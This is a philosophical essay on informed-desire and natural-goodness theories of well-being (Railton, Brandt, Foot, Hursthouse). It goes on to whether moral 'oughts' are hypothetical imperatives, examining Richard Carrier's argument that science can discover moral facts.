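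Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids, and what will happen if he goes without them. He would therefore want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids and not milk. Railton says that a person has an objective interest in whatever their fully informed self would want them to want in this way, and he defines a person's good as whatever would satisfy such an interest. He calls this good "non-moral" because it concerns what benefits the person and does not settle what is right. He treats moral rightness separately, by taking everyone's interests into account.

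### Why this is meant to be a natural fact

Railton uses a comparison with taste to explain how Lonnie-Plus's advice can be an empirical matter even though nobody can ask him for it. Sugar tastes sweet to most people because of facts about sugar, the human tongue and the conditions in which people eat it. Railton calls these underlying facts the "reduction basis" of the sweetness. The claim about Lonnie rests on the same ordinary kind of facts: how much water he has lost, how his body handles milk, which drinks he can buy, and which tastes he has or could acquire.

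On Railton's view, these facts make clear fluids good for Lonnie, and Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects them. He compares A+ to an observer who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The observer gives that figure because it is the actual chance, and the judgement does not affect the chance. Thornton, in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, makes the related point that the facts are about the real person's dispositions, not about other possible worlds. If so, A+ is a way of describing a fact about A, which holds even though A+ could not exist.

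Railton also argues that facts about people's interests can explain how they fare. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad's wants matched his interests better. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie may have been sure he needed milk.

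Lonnie can even come to want the right thing without understanding why. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up, another familiar drink. He buys several bottles and wakes up feeling much better. After a few more trips and illnesses, he has come to want clear drinks and dislike milk when he is ill abroad. Railton thinks that trial and error shapes many desires in this way. Human beings who never came to want roughly what they needed would not have survived long.

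Railton draws some loose predictions from this. Other things being equal, people should judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and better still as they gain experience. They should agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, as in their basic motives, and where trial and error works well. He does not claim to know that these predictions are correct, only that they match what most people think. The high ratings for family care in all 42 countries of the social motives surveys fit the prediction about agreement, but they also fit several rival theories.

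Railton does not expect the learning process to be reliable. People may never have the experience that would correct them, and cultures can teach desires that run against people's interests as easily as they pass on useful ones. Evolved motives may also lead us away from what we would find most satisfying, because most of our evolution took place in conditions unlike today's. Arnhart treats a long evolutionary history as a mark of the desires that count, but by Railton's test a desire could have that history and still be a poor guide to a person's good today.

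### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt, whom Railton credits as an influence, had proposed a more direct test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired", which he could define without value words. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes the test as repeatedly confronting a person who wants something for its own sake with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is irrational if it would not survive this and rational if it would, where "rational" means only that it is not irrational to have the desire.

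Brandt called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", although no therapist uses exactly this method. He excluded praise and blame, rewards and punishments, the influence of admired people, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of them might pass on somebody else's values. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper quotes his description of it as "value-free reflection".

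Sennett's most telling objection is that some desires will survive the treatment even though nearly everyone would call them irrational. A man may eat compulsively while knowing what it is doing to him, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his job, his family and his friends. Neither lacks information. Brandt saw that some dispositions learned very early might resist any amount of evidence, and he accepted that his definition made them rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake.

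Railton's test handles these cases better because it depends on what the fully informed person, A+, thinks of a craving, whereas Brandt's depends on whether the craving survives full exposure to the facts. An alcoholic who knows all the facts may long for a drink as much as ever. But if asked what he would want himself to want if he were back in his old position, he would presumably say that he would want to be free of the craving. Railton's test would not help with an alcoholic who, knowing everything, was content to drink himself to death, because Railton's definition implies that drink would be good for that man.

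Sennett also asks why a desire's response to facts should matter so much. Drugs and conditioning can change desires too, and a therapist could just as easily define a sound desire as one that survives them. With beliefs, there is good reason to single out evidence, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, and drugs that change beliefs usually do so by disrupting how people normally form them. Sennett doubts that anyone has shown the same about desires. This objection has some force against Brandt, who presented his test as a psychological discovery, but less against the test itself. People who learn that they wanted something only because they misunderstood it usually stop trusting the desire.

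### Whether anyone could know enough

Lonnie-Plus needs to know only a little physiology. Choosing a career, a marriage or a religion takes much more knowledge, and critics have argued that no one, real or imagined, could have enough. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach was unworkable. Connie Rosati published a related criticism the following year.

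Rosati's argument, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, starts from the difference between choosing a life and choosing an ice cream. Someone can taste licorice and then peach, and compare them without becoming a different person. But to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others from the inside, a person must have developed certain sensibilities, which they must have stifled to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives from the inside would be so changeable that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer one to the other.

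Sobel considers ways an informed self might acquire the experience. The online essay *Against utilitarianism*, in which a writer known as gwern reconstructs his argument, describes two of them. The informed self might live the candidate lives one after another and remember them all. But then it would know too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would, since not knowing about the alternatives is part of what some lives are like. Or it might forget each life before starting the next. The separate judgements it formed in each life could then contradict one another, with nothing to determine which is right.

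So much knowledge might also damage the adviser's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Loeb suggested that a person who knew everything might become suicidally depressed or neurotic, or go mad. In that case, it is hard to see why the adviser's wishes should have any bearing on an ordinary person's welfare.

Railton foresaw some of this and treats it as a problem of measurement. Giving people the information needed to reveal their interests may change the psychology one hopes to observe. Survey questions can also change the preferences they are meant to measure, but social scientists allow for such effects and don't conclude that there are no preferences. Railton wants a theory of how the information changes people's psychology, so that the change can be allowed for in the same way.

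Railton gives doubters two reasons to think there is a definite fact about what A+ would want. First, people often know how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief is a long series of small ones, so perhaps the answers can be extended step by step to A+. Second, he observes that people whose desires differ a great deal tend to have different beliefs too. If so, settling all of someone's beliefs might come close to settling their desires. Railton calls both assumptions big ifs, and the first requires that the order in which a person learns things does not affect what they end up wanting.

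Rosati's example challenges that assumption. Someone who learned sympathy first might never find obtuseness attractive, and someone who began with obtuseness might never see the point of sympathy. If so, "what A+ would want" has no single answer, because it depends on which A+ we imagine. Railton can accept some of this, since he allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that more than one life would be best for A. A commenter on gwern's essay similarly suggested that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others a different one, then perhaps neither life is better, and a theory of well-being need not rank them. On either reply, the test cannot settle some large choices, but its results for small ones, such as Lonnie's, are unaffected.

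Norlin suggests a more modest change, replacing everything there is to know with everything the person is capable of knowing. This avoids the need for an impossible adviser, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept it. But a person's good would then depend on how much they could understand, so a dull man and a clever man in the same trouble might have different interests merely because only the clever one could follow the doctor's explanation.

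### Whether the corrections carry values of their own

In a 2005 paper, David Enoch raised a different difficulty by comparing our desires to a watch. It makes sense to check that a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, checking would be pointless, because the reading would always be correct. Similarly, if our desires make things good for us, it is unclear why we should correct them. The natural reason is that they might not match what is really good, but anyone who gives that reason already thinks that the good is something other than what we desire. Enoch suspected that philosophers had introduced the corrections to get the answers they already believed in.

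Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defended informed desire, although he had attacked full information fifteen years earlier. He argued that information matters because it shows people what an option would really be like, so that they want the option itself and not a mistaken picture of it. Researchers who want to discover which ice cream someone likes best, for example, may clean the person's palate between samples, change the order of the flavours and check that no toothpaste affects the first taste. They can do all this without having a view about which flavour is best. Sobel added that a full-information test would be a strange way to rig the result, since a common complaint against it is that nobody knows what a fully informed person would want.

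This seems a good answer as far as information goes, but the other conditions philosophers usually add, such as calm, time to reflect and freedom from pressure, are more troublesome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that those conditions are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. A man may decide at his desk not to marry, then decide the opposite when he meets his girlfriend off a train. Toothpaste obviously distorts the taste of ice cream, but it is much less obvious whether the man's excitement distorts his judgement or informs it, and no experiment will show which state of mind to use as the standard.

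Shemmer finds another hidden assumption in the relation between A+ and A. An adviser who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his ordinary self may have a perverse wish to see the latter suffer. The natural way to rule this out is to require that A+ be benevolent. But being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote their well-being, which is what the account is meant to define, so the definition would be circular.

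Railton's instruction that A+ should imagine being in A's position helps here, because hardly anyone wants to suffer pointlessly, but it does not remove the problem altogether. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert would want his ordinary self to believe as well, even after imagining himself in that position, yet the ordinary self could reasonably decline. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and his appeal to measurement is meant to cover this. But physicists can correct for the heat a thermometer adds to water because the water had a temperature beforehand. If the facts allow both belief and unbelief, it is unclear what A's interest was beforehand.

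Railton can return here to the uranium example. The facts about A come first, and the adviser is only a device for detecting them, so a faulty adviser does not abolish the interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an answer to the charge that informed-desire theories get things backwards, since good advice depends on our interests. The entry then raises the question of what makes certain facts count as good for someone, if the advice does not. Lonnie-Plus knows both Lonnie's shoe size and his state of hydration. On Railton's account, the second fact seems to differ from the first in that Lonnie-Plus would respond to it. That may be enough, since human taste picks out sweetness from the many chemical properties of sugar without putting it there. But it means that Railton cannot give up the adviser altogether, so the doubts about how to specify him remain.

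### David and the music festival

The most recent objection concerns things that are good for a person in themselves. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie as a means to health, and everyone assumes that he wants to be healthy. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes a case where we can't assume a similar desire. David is also miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, which is broadcasting only dull news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music would be good for him in itself. It is unclear how anyone could tell that David-Plus would want David to go.

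Zhuang argues that each possible answer damages the theory:

- If only David-Plus can tell, then what is good for David rests in the end on what David himself thinks is good for him. Zhuang regards this as circular, because the theory has not reduced David's good to anything else.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind and not on independent facts. The answer also fails for people who have never heard music but would love it.
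- If we can tell because David would become a music lover once fully informed, the actual David may still feel nothing for music. Zhuang sees no reason why he should go to a festival that he would not enjoy, so the theory has lost its normative force, its power to give David a reason.

The first of these confuses whether a fact exists with whether outsiders can discover it. Zhuang expects this reply and answers that the theory would still contain personal desires that nobody had explained. Railton could say that David's capacity to enjoy music depends on his brain and his history, and that scientists may one day explain it even if they can't now.

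The objection from independence also seems to miss Railton's position. By calling interests objective, he means that they do not depend on what anyone believes about them, and he never claims that they are independent of psychology. He compares them to a person's weight and income, which depend on past choices but do not change just because someone thinks differently about them. David's love of music is the same kind of fact, and he could love music without realising it.

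Only Zhuang's last point weakens the account somewhat. Part of it is easily answered, because David-Plus would know if David was going to be bored and would not send him. Sobel's pineapple example also helps, since a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to may still benefit from eating some if they would love it. But this explains only why the festival would be good for David, not why that fact should matter to him now. Railton's answer is about psychology. When people wonder whether they really want something, they usually suspect that they know too little or have not thought clearly. Learning that they would still want it with full knowledge should settle the doubt, and learning that they would not should strengthen it. Railton grants that reason and logic may not require this adjustment, and that it might be "merely psychological".

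Rosati doubted even the psychological claim that people care what their informed selves would want for them. In one of her cases, which Norlin describes, a woman offends her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self can feel how much this hurts them and would want her to stop. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may care no more about this advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written in reply to Rosati, counts a person's ideals among their motives, so the woman might listen because she would like to be kinder. Only some people would. Norlin rightly calls this an empirical question, but if the answer varies from person to person, so does the influence of informed desires, and Zhuang is right that Railton has not shown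 that they give everyone a reason.

Zhuang concludes that defenders of the theory might still find another way of learning what A+ would want, or another explanation of how natural facts give rise to a person's deepest interests. Thornton's objection is broader and harder to answer. He finds it odd that Railton doesn't explain how anything in a world of facts could make a value judgement correct or incorrect.

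### Needs and felt desires

Fales instead leaves desires out of the standard altogether. He uses desiderata, the things that help an organism flourish whether or not it desires them. He avoids the word "needs" because many worthwhile things are not strictly necessary. A person can live without music or close friends, though most people live better with them. People also do not always crave what they lack. Sailors with scurvy felt pain and exhaustion but did not crave vitamin C.

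Fales and Railton agree about Lonnie, who would be short of water whatever anyone wanted. They would disagree about a man who knows everything relevant and still does not want friends. His solitude may be good for him by Railton's test, but by Fales's it may be a loss that he fails to notice. Fales makes a similar point about obligation in reply to Arnhart, who thinks that psychopaths have no moral obligations because they lack the social feelings on which obligation depends. Fales argues that a psychopath can know that an act is wrong, and that we can hold him responsible for it, even if he feels no inclination to refrain.

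Flourishing is hard to define. Botanists can tell that a plant needs water and sunshine by seeing what happens when it goes without, and doctors can tell that people need water in the same way. But Fales also wonders whether human beings might evolve "higher or better ends" than the ones they have, and recalls Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied pig. He asks what standard we could use to judge such an improvement and does not supply one. Several philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have tried to find the standard in the way a species lives.

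### Foot, Thompson and Hursthouse

One of them was the British philosopher Philippa Foot, best known outside philosophy for introducing the Trolley Problem, about whether one may redirect a danger from five people to one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that calling a person good is the same kind of judgement as calling an oak's roots good. Only living things and their parts, characteristics and activities have this sort of goodness. According to Lott's *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, she first planned to name the book after the "grammar" of such judgements, meaning their logical connections.

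Foot took the first step of the argument from the American philosopher Michael Thompson. Biologists and naturalists often use sentences such as "Rabbits are herbivores" or "Cats have four legs" (examples from Levy 2009), which Thompson calls Aristotelian categoricals. They describe how a kind of creature lives, not what is true of all or most of its members. Some cats have lost a leg, and "Humans have 32 teeth" is a sentence of this kind although most people have fewer. Because such sentences describe how the kind lives, they provide a standard for individuals. An oak with shallow, weak roots is defective, because oaks have deep, sturdy roots that hold them up.

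Only some facts about a species give rise to a standard. Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, explains that a trait counts as good in Foot's sense if it is an "Aristotelian necessity", something on which part of the organism's way of life depends. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that hunts by itself is defective. Foot thinks that human beings similarly depend on cooperation. People live by making plans with one another, which they could not do if nobody kept their word, so a habitual promise-breaker has a defect of character. He would have this defect even if he had no wish to change and no amount of information would give him one.

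Foot was partly answering expressivists, and philosophers who thought that to call something good is to recommend it. Land reports in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot* that she objected that they would have to explain evaluations of an organism's traits by asking which traits one should choose if one were that organism, which she found absurd. Railton's test has a somewhat similar form, since A+ has to put himself in A's place. Railton sensibly applies it only to creatures that have wants, so his account doesn't cover oaks. For Foot, by contrast, "good" has the same meaning when applied to roots, wolves and people.

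Rosalind Hursthouse gave the most influential account of what a human way of life aims at. She names four ends: survival, reproduction, enjoyment without pain, and a group that functions well. All living things share the first two, but each species pursues them in its own way. Penguins, for example, raise their young differently from lions. Humans pursue their ends by reasoning about them, while other animals act on instinct. On her view, a good human being pursues the four ends in accordance with reason.

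### Darwinian functions and ugly human traits

Biologists still speak of what a heart is for, but in a narrower sense than Aristotle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in Darwinian biology a part's function is its contribution to the organism's survival and reproduction in the environment where it evolved. This sense is not much use for correcting desires. A taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors find energy, and Railton observes that people go on eating more sugar even in societies that know it harms their health. The desire still performs its old function while making them ill. Functions of this kind also belong to parts of organisms, not whole organisms, so a biologist can know what the heart is for without knowing what a human being is for.

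Thompson's sentences avoid this difficulty because they describe how creatures live, not how natural selection produced them. But this makes it hard to say which of the sentences are true. "Wolves hunt in packs" is a fair description, but young wolves commonly leave their birth pack and travel alone before they find a mate. Whether such a wolf is defective or behaving normally for its age depends on which sentence one starts from. Field biologists can report how often wolves hunt alone and what happens to them, but Thompson insists that the frequency does not decide the matter.

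The choice matters far more for human beings. The Stanford entry lists among our less attractive habits destroying the environment, fighting wars over ideology, and confining our altruism to a small circle of family and friends. All of these are arguably characteristic of the species. If "humans keep their promises" sets a standard by which the promise-breaker is defective, it is hard to see why "humans go to war for their beliefs" doesn't set one by which the pacifist is. People have also restrained their appetites for very long periods. Fales points out that hunter-gatherers have in most known cases deliberately suppressed the desires for wealth, status and prestige. Human beings have therefore both indulged and restrained the same desires, and the record by itself does not show which is the human way.

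Foot and Hursthouse answer by appealing to reason. Human beings live by deliberating, and the central human virtue is what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the ability to reason well about how to act. Ideological war is unreasonable, so it is not part of the characteristic human life in the relevant sense, however often it happens. Courage, generosity and humility are part of human flourishing, and lacking them is a defect.

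This saves the theory from its worst consequences but changes what it rests on. The appeal to reason works only if "reasoning well" means more than finding efficient means, because generals do that too. It has to include seeing that the war is not worth fighting, which is already a judgement about how people ought to live. Critics conclude that the account is circular, because it defines a good person by the human way of life and the human way of life by what a good person would do. They also ask why the human species is relevant at all if reason is what separates sound desires from mistaken ones. Kant made that objection to Aristotle, holding that ethics depends on the form of practical reason, not the form of human life.

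Some members of the tradition accept much of this. Hursthouse denies that ethics is applied biology. John McDowell holds that science does not investigate human nature in the sense that matters to ethics, and Micah Lott has argued that neo-Aristotelians should stop claiming to be naturalists. Levy grants that Foot may have described a real kind of goodness, but doubts that it can support an account of practical reason or a more or less traditional list of virtues. Levy's position seems the best supported of these. It makes sense to call an oak or an eye defective, but the further such judgements move from organs to conduct, the more they rely on moral views the person making them already held.

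### How much each standard leaves to research

Informed desire leaves the most to empirical study. Its defenders have to make one judgement that is not plainly scientific, about which corrections to apply to a person's desires. Nearly everything else is a question for doctors, psychologists and anthropologists, such as whether milk worsens dehydration, whether David would enjoy the festival, and whether people who got what they wanted were glad of it afterwards. Nobody can create A+, but researchers can compare people's desires before and after they gain relevant experience, and they can ask people who have lived in two ways which they prefer.

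The results would be least clear in the cases where Rosati would expect them to be. Suppose most people who have children are glad they did, and most who chose not to are glad of that. Researchers could establish both facts and still not know which choice would have been better for a particular woman, because each group may have come to value the life it has. The same kind of research would work very well for Lonnie, whose tastes hardly change from one drink to the next.

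On questions of health, Fales's desiderata are just as open to research, and in some ways more so, because a doctor can measure dehydration without asking what anyone wants. Outside medicine, researchers would first need an account of flourishing, and biologists cannot give them one. Foot's and Hursthouse's theories give science the smallest role. Natural history describes how people live, but we need an ethical judgement about what is reasonable to decide which parts of the description count.

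The informed-desire standard corrects ignorance and confusion but not character, a limitation that Arnhart in particular may not want to accept. Railton accepts that some people may be made so that they need unappetising things to flourish, and thinks it wishful to deny this. He would say that a cruel person's satisfactions are morally bad, but not that they are bad for that person. The consistent, well-informed man who wants above all to dominate other people therefore passes Railton's test, and Arnhart's appeal to reflection could not exclude him either.

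## From wanting to "ought"

When a reader asked Arnhart whether human nature ought to persist, he answered that his morality rests on hypothetical imperatives. The term comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought morality could not consist of this kind of "ought". Anyone who grounds "ought" in desire therefore has to show that Kant was wrong or that people can manage without the kind of morality he had in mind.

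### Kant's two kinds of imperative

For Kant, a hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something a person wants or might want. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the person wants. "Keep your receipts if you want to claim expenses" is hypothetical, and someone with no expenses to claim can ignore it. Kant thought moral demands were categorical, because a liar can't excuse himself by saying he has no interest in honesty. By "imperative" Kant meant claims about what someone ought to do as well as commands, so an imperative in his sense can be true or false.

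Kant counted both rules of skill and rules of prudence as hypothetical, as Foot explains in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971). A rule of skill, such as how to make a wall stand up, matters only to people who want a wall. Rules of prudence are about how to be happy, and Kant believed that everyone necessarily wants to be happy. A hypothetical imperative can therefore apply to all humans if they all have the relevant desire. Arnhart relies on natural desires in the same way. If nearly everyone wants friends, then "if you want friends, keep your promises" applies to nearly everyone, although it is still hypothetical.

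Such an imperative can also be an empirical finding. For example, researchers can check that surgeons want their patients to live and that more patients live when the instruments are sterile. Once they know both, they can drop the "if" and say that surgeons ought to sterilise their instruments.

People who ground moral facts in desires have assumed that people ought to take the best means to their ends. Some philosophers regard this as a principle of reason that no experiment could confirm. Others think it is part of what "ought" means. *On 'Moral Facts Naturally Exist (And Science Could Find Them)' (Pt. 2)* (2011), a post by Garren on the blog Words, Ideas, and Things, follows Finlay in holding that an "ought" is incomplete until we add an end. "You ought to eat green vegetables" may mean that eating them is the available option most likely to keep your risk of liver cancer low. Medical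 researchers can test this claim, and it can be true of someone who doesn't care about liver cancer.

Dropping the "if" is more dangerous when the desire is a bad one. If a man wants to poison his aunt without her noticing, he should choose a poison with no taste, but it doesn't follow that he should poison her. Even leaving morality aside, he has other desires, such as staying out of prison. To say what he ought to do, we need to know what he wants overall and how much each thing matters to him.

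### Foot on morality and etiquette

Kant's view that moral judgements could not be hypothetical imperatives seemed beyond question to most philosophers until Philippa Foot challenged it in her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. She began by granting part of Kant's case. If we tell a traveller to take a certain train and then learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice, but we do not withdraw "you shouldn't do that" when we learn that a cheat has no wish to be fair.

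But people use "should" in the same way for rules that nobody thinks have special authority. According to etiquette, a person who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. These rules apply even to people who don't care about them, yet such people may reasonably ask why they should follow them. So the way we use "should" in morality cannot show that morality gives everyone a reason to act.

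Foot also rejected the idea that morality is set apart by the irrationality of immoral people. She thought that people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and an amoral man may be serving his very well. She wrote that he can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency", even if he wants others not to do to him what he plans to do to them.

Another possibility is that we simply have to do what morality requires. Foot examined the ordinary uses of "have to" and found that none fits the moral case. A man has to go along if stronger men are dragging him, a person with a bad cold has to stay in bed to avoid getting worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she keeps the job. Foot suspected that the moral "have to" expresses a feeling that strict teaching has left in us, much as people can feel that they are falling without believing that they are moving.

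Many readers thought this would destroy morality, since a good person does what is right because it is right, not for some further purpose. Foot blamed this fear on Kant's belief that people who aren't acting from duty are always after their own pleasure. A man may care about the suffering of others and want, "quite simply, their good". Another may act justly because he loves truth and liberty, or honestly because he wants to live openly with his neighbours. Such people have the virtues even if no categorical imperative exists. She compared them to the citizens of Leningrad, who held out through the German siege with only their shared devotion to the city to keep them going. She thought we might do better to see ourselves as volunteers in the fight against inhumanity.

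Her argument undermines less of morality than the comparison with etiquette suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she never gave up her earlier view that facts about human life determine what morality requires. On this view, cruelty is wrong whatever the cruel man wants, and his desires affect only whether he has a reason to stop. She also still thought that self-interest gives people reasons regardless of their desires, so she did not believe that every "ought" depends on wanting something.

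In his blog post *Philippa Foot and the Hypothetical Imperatives of Natural Goodness* (2010), Arnhart calls Foot's 1972 paper one of his favourite essays in contemporary moral philosophy. But he goes further than Foot by making both what is good and people's reasons for pursuing it depend on desire.

### How far Foot moved away from it

The 1972 paper gave the second of Foot's three answers to the question of why anyone should be moral. Her first, in "Moral Beliefs" (late 1950s), was that the virtues are in everybody's interest. She compared being unjust to having an injured limb. People need their hands and legs whatever they want to do, and to do anything among other people they also need the practices of trust and respect that justice makes possible.

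The obvious objection is the case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "tight corner", in which a person loses everything by acting justly. Foot first replied that critics should look at the value of being a just person, not at what someone loses through a single act. She later cited the objection as one reason she changed her mind.

Her last answer is in *Natural Goodness*. As Voorhoeve (2009) explains in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with her, she came to think that recognising moral reasons and acting on them is part of being rational. On this view, no further reason can be given for doing what it is rational to do. In "Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?", she explained why her earlier attempts had failed. In a passage that a contributor quotes in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, an online discussion, she blamed a "more or less Humean theory of reasons for action",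 meaning the assumption that reasons depend on the agent's desires.

Some of Foot's admirers have understated this change. She identified the assumption behind her 1972 argument and called it a mistake. Yet the historian and philosopher Richard Carrier wrote in 2013 that her last work tested the limits of her 1972 view without explicitly abandoning it, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci says on his blog Rationally Speaking that she was later at least ambiguous about it. Her change of mind does not show that the 1972 argument is bad, and readers who find her later theory circular may prefer her earlier view.

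### Carrier's argument

Carrier has tried to turn Foot's 1972 position into a proof that science can discover moral facts. The occasion was a contest in which Sam Harris offered a prize for the best essay of up to 1,000 words against the argument of his book *The Moral Landscape*. Carrier thought that Harris was right but argued badly, and he offered his own version, which runs as follows:

1. Moral truth must rest on truth, so nobody can claim to know a moral conclusion that depends on a false belief.
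2. The moral is what you ought to do above all else.
3. Every "ought" is a hypothetical imperative.
4. People make all their decisions in the hope of being as satisfied with their lives as their circumstances allow.
5. What would most satisfy a particular person in particular circumstances is a fact that science can discover.
6. Human beings share much of their biology, psychology and environment, so some of these facts are true of everyone.

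If nobody wants anything more strongly than a satisfying life, then the imperatives for achieving one override all others, and by step 2 they are the moral imperatives. Scientists can discover these imperatives, some of which apply to everyone.

Carrier shortened the argument to two premises in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* (2025). One is that true moral facts can only be the imperatives that supersede all others. The other is that for any rational agent, some true hypothetical imperatives supersede all others. He replaces satisfaction as the starting point with the claim that a rational agent must at least have the goal of being rational, and argues that further goals follow from this one in any universe.

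Few people would quarrel with step 1. Step 2 decides what the argument is about, and critics have attacked it most.

### What "overriding" defines

Carrier defends step 2 by arguing that if "moral" meant anything else, some moral demands would conflict with what you ought to do above all else. He concludes that those demands would not be true, since you ought not to follow them.

Garren replies that a true "ought" need not give a reason to the person it is about. He argues that "Josephine ought not fire her pistol into the air when she celebrates" can be true because firing it would cause more suffering than joy, even if Josephine doesn't care about that and has no reason to put the pistol away. Carrier answered in the comments that this allows a true "ought" for every end someone could think of, and that these would contradict one another. They don't, since "to catch the ferry, you ought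 to leave now" and "to finish your lunch, you ought to stay" are both true. You still have to choose, and Carrier's theory is about which "ought" to follow, given what you most want. Garren objects that philosophers already call following that "ought" "acting rationally", and that renaming it "acting morally" is a public-relations move.

Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. Many philosophers, including Kant, have thought that moral demands override all others. It doesn't follow that whatever overrides all other demands is moral, just as the fact that all whales are mammals doesn't mean that all mammals are whales. Carrier needs moral demands and overriding demands to be the same thing. He accepts that this makes eating well a moral matter, because he thinks it rests on a moral imperative to avoid unnecessary harm.

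The definition also puts no limit on what morality might require. Carrier (2025) says that concern for others is not part of the definition, and that only evidence can rule out the possibility that selfishness is the one true morality. A reader of Rationally Speaking raised the case of slave owners who were perfectly content. According to this reader, Carrier answers that owning slaves would be moral for them if it really did give them the most satisfying lives, although he doubts that it did. The reader thought that no definition of morality can leave that possibility open.

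Carrier's general answer to such objections is that people who dislike a true conclusion will just have to accept it. This would be fair if he had discovered something surprising about morality. But critics question whether he has defined the word correctly, and what competent speakers find absurd is good evidence about that. Foot faced a similar question in the 1950s, when she considered a man who thinks it his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that nobody can intelligibly call this a moral duty unless it has some connection with human good or harm.

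Step 2 on its own picks out whatever a person has most reason to do, which may be neither moral nor prudent. Once step 4 makes a satisfying life the supreme aim, step 2 picks out what is prudent. Carrier's definition also rules out the most distinctive claim in Foot's 1972 paper, that a man could be a villain without making any mistake. By his definition, a man who makes no mistake of fact or logic is doing what is moral.

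### Whether every true "ought" depends on a desire

For step 3, Carrier (2025) argues that an "ought" that serves none of a person's goals gives that person no reason to act on it, and so cannot be true. He also thinks Kant's own imperatives are hypothetical. Kant wrote that a person who does their duty finds a greater inner worth in themselves, and that even the most hardened scoundrel wants this. Carrier reads this as a claim that if you want inner worth, you should do your duty.

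A follower of Kant would answer that the scoundrel's wish comes from recognising the demand, and that without a prior demand there would be no inner worth for him to want. Carrier adds that anyone who doesn't want inner worth would want it if they had enough information and reasoned without fallacy. If reason can produce this desire in anyone, whatever they wanted before, it is unclear how much Carrier's view differs from that of Kant, who held that reason by itself can move people to act. If reason can produce it only in people who already have suitable desires, Carrier has no grounds for claiming that anyone would come to want inner worth.

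Foot's view gives him little support here. She thought that self-interest gives people reasons whether or not they want what is in their interest, so a smoker who is indifferent to his future health still has a reason to stop. According to step 3, the smoker has no such reason unless he would care about his health if he knew more.

Pigliucci accepts step 3 but denies that it makes ethics a science. He points out in Rationally Speaking that mathematicians can put their aims in the same form. If you want to prove Pythagoras's theorem, you need certain axioms and deductions, but that doesn't make geometry empirical. One of his readers replied that the cases differ, since we learn what helps people flourish by observation and what a proof requires by reasoning. Both points seem right. The conditional form doesn't make a claim scientific, but "if you want a satisfying life, keep your friends"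 is empirical because of what it is about, as long as "a satisfying life" means something researchers can observe.

The form of a hypothetical imperative also doesn't determine which aim to have. Carrier claims that the theories of Mill, Kant and Aristotle all reduce to systems of hypothetical imperatives, and so to one another. A reader of Rationally Speaking suggested an easy way of doing this, by saying that if you want to be moral in Kant's sense, you should do one thing, and if you want to be a utilitarian, you should do another. Someone else compared this to unifying astronomy by saying that if you agree with Ptolemy, the Sun goes round the Earth, and if you agree with Copernicus, the Earth goes round the Sun.

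### Whether everyone seeks satisfaction

Carrier relies on step 4 to choose between aims. In 2013, he treated it as an empirical hypothesis about *Homo sapiens* and said he knew of nothing that disconfirmed it. But he also had an answer to each apparent exception. In his view, someone who would rather die than do something despicable has chosen the most satisfying option left. Someone who makes a sacrifice for others does it because refusing would satisfy them less. Someone who chooses badly was ignorant or irrational, and would have chosen differently otherwise. It is hard to think of any behaviour that could count against a hypothesis defended in this way.

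In replies to readers of the 2025 paper, Carrier stopped claiming that it was an empirical matter whether everyone seeks satisfaction. He wrote that whatever state an agent prefers is by definition the most fulfilling one for that agent, even if the agent is satisfied by being dissatisfied. On this version, it is true as a matter of logic that everyone seeks satisfaction.

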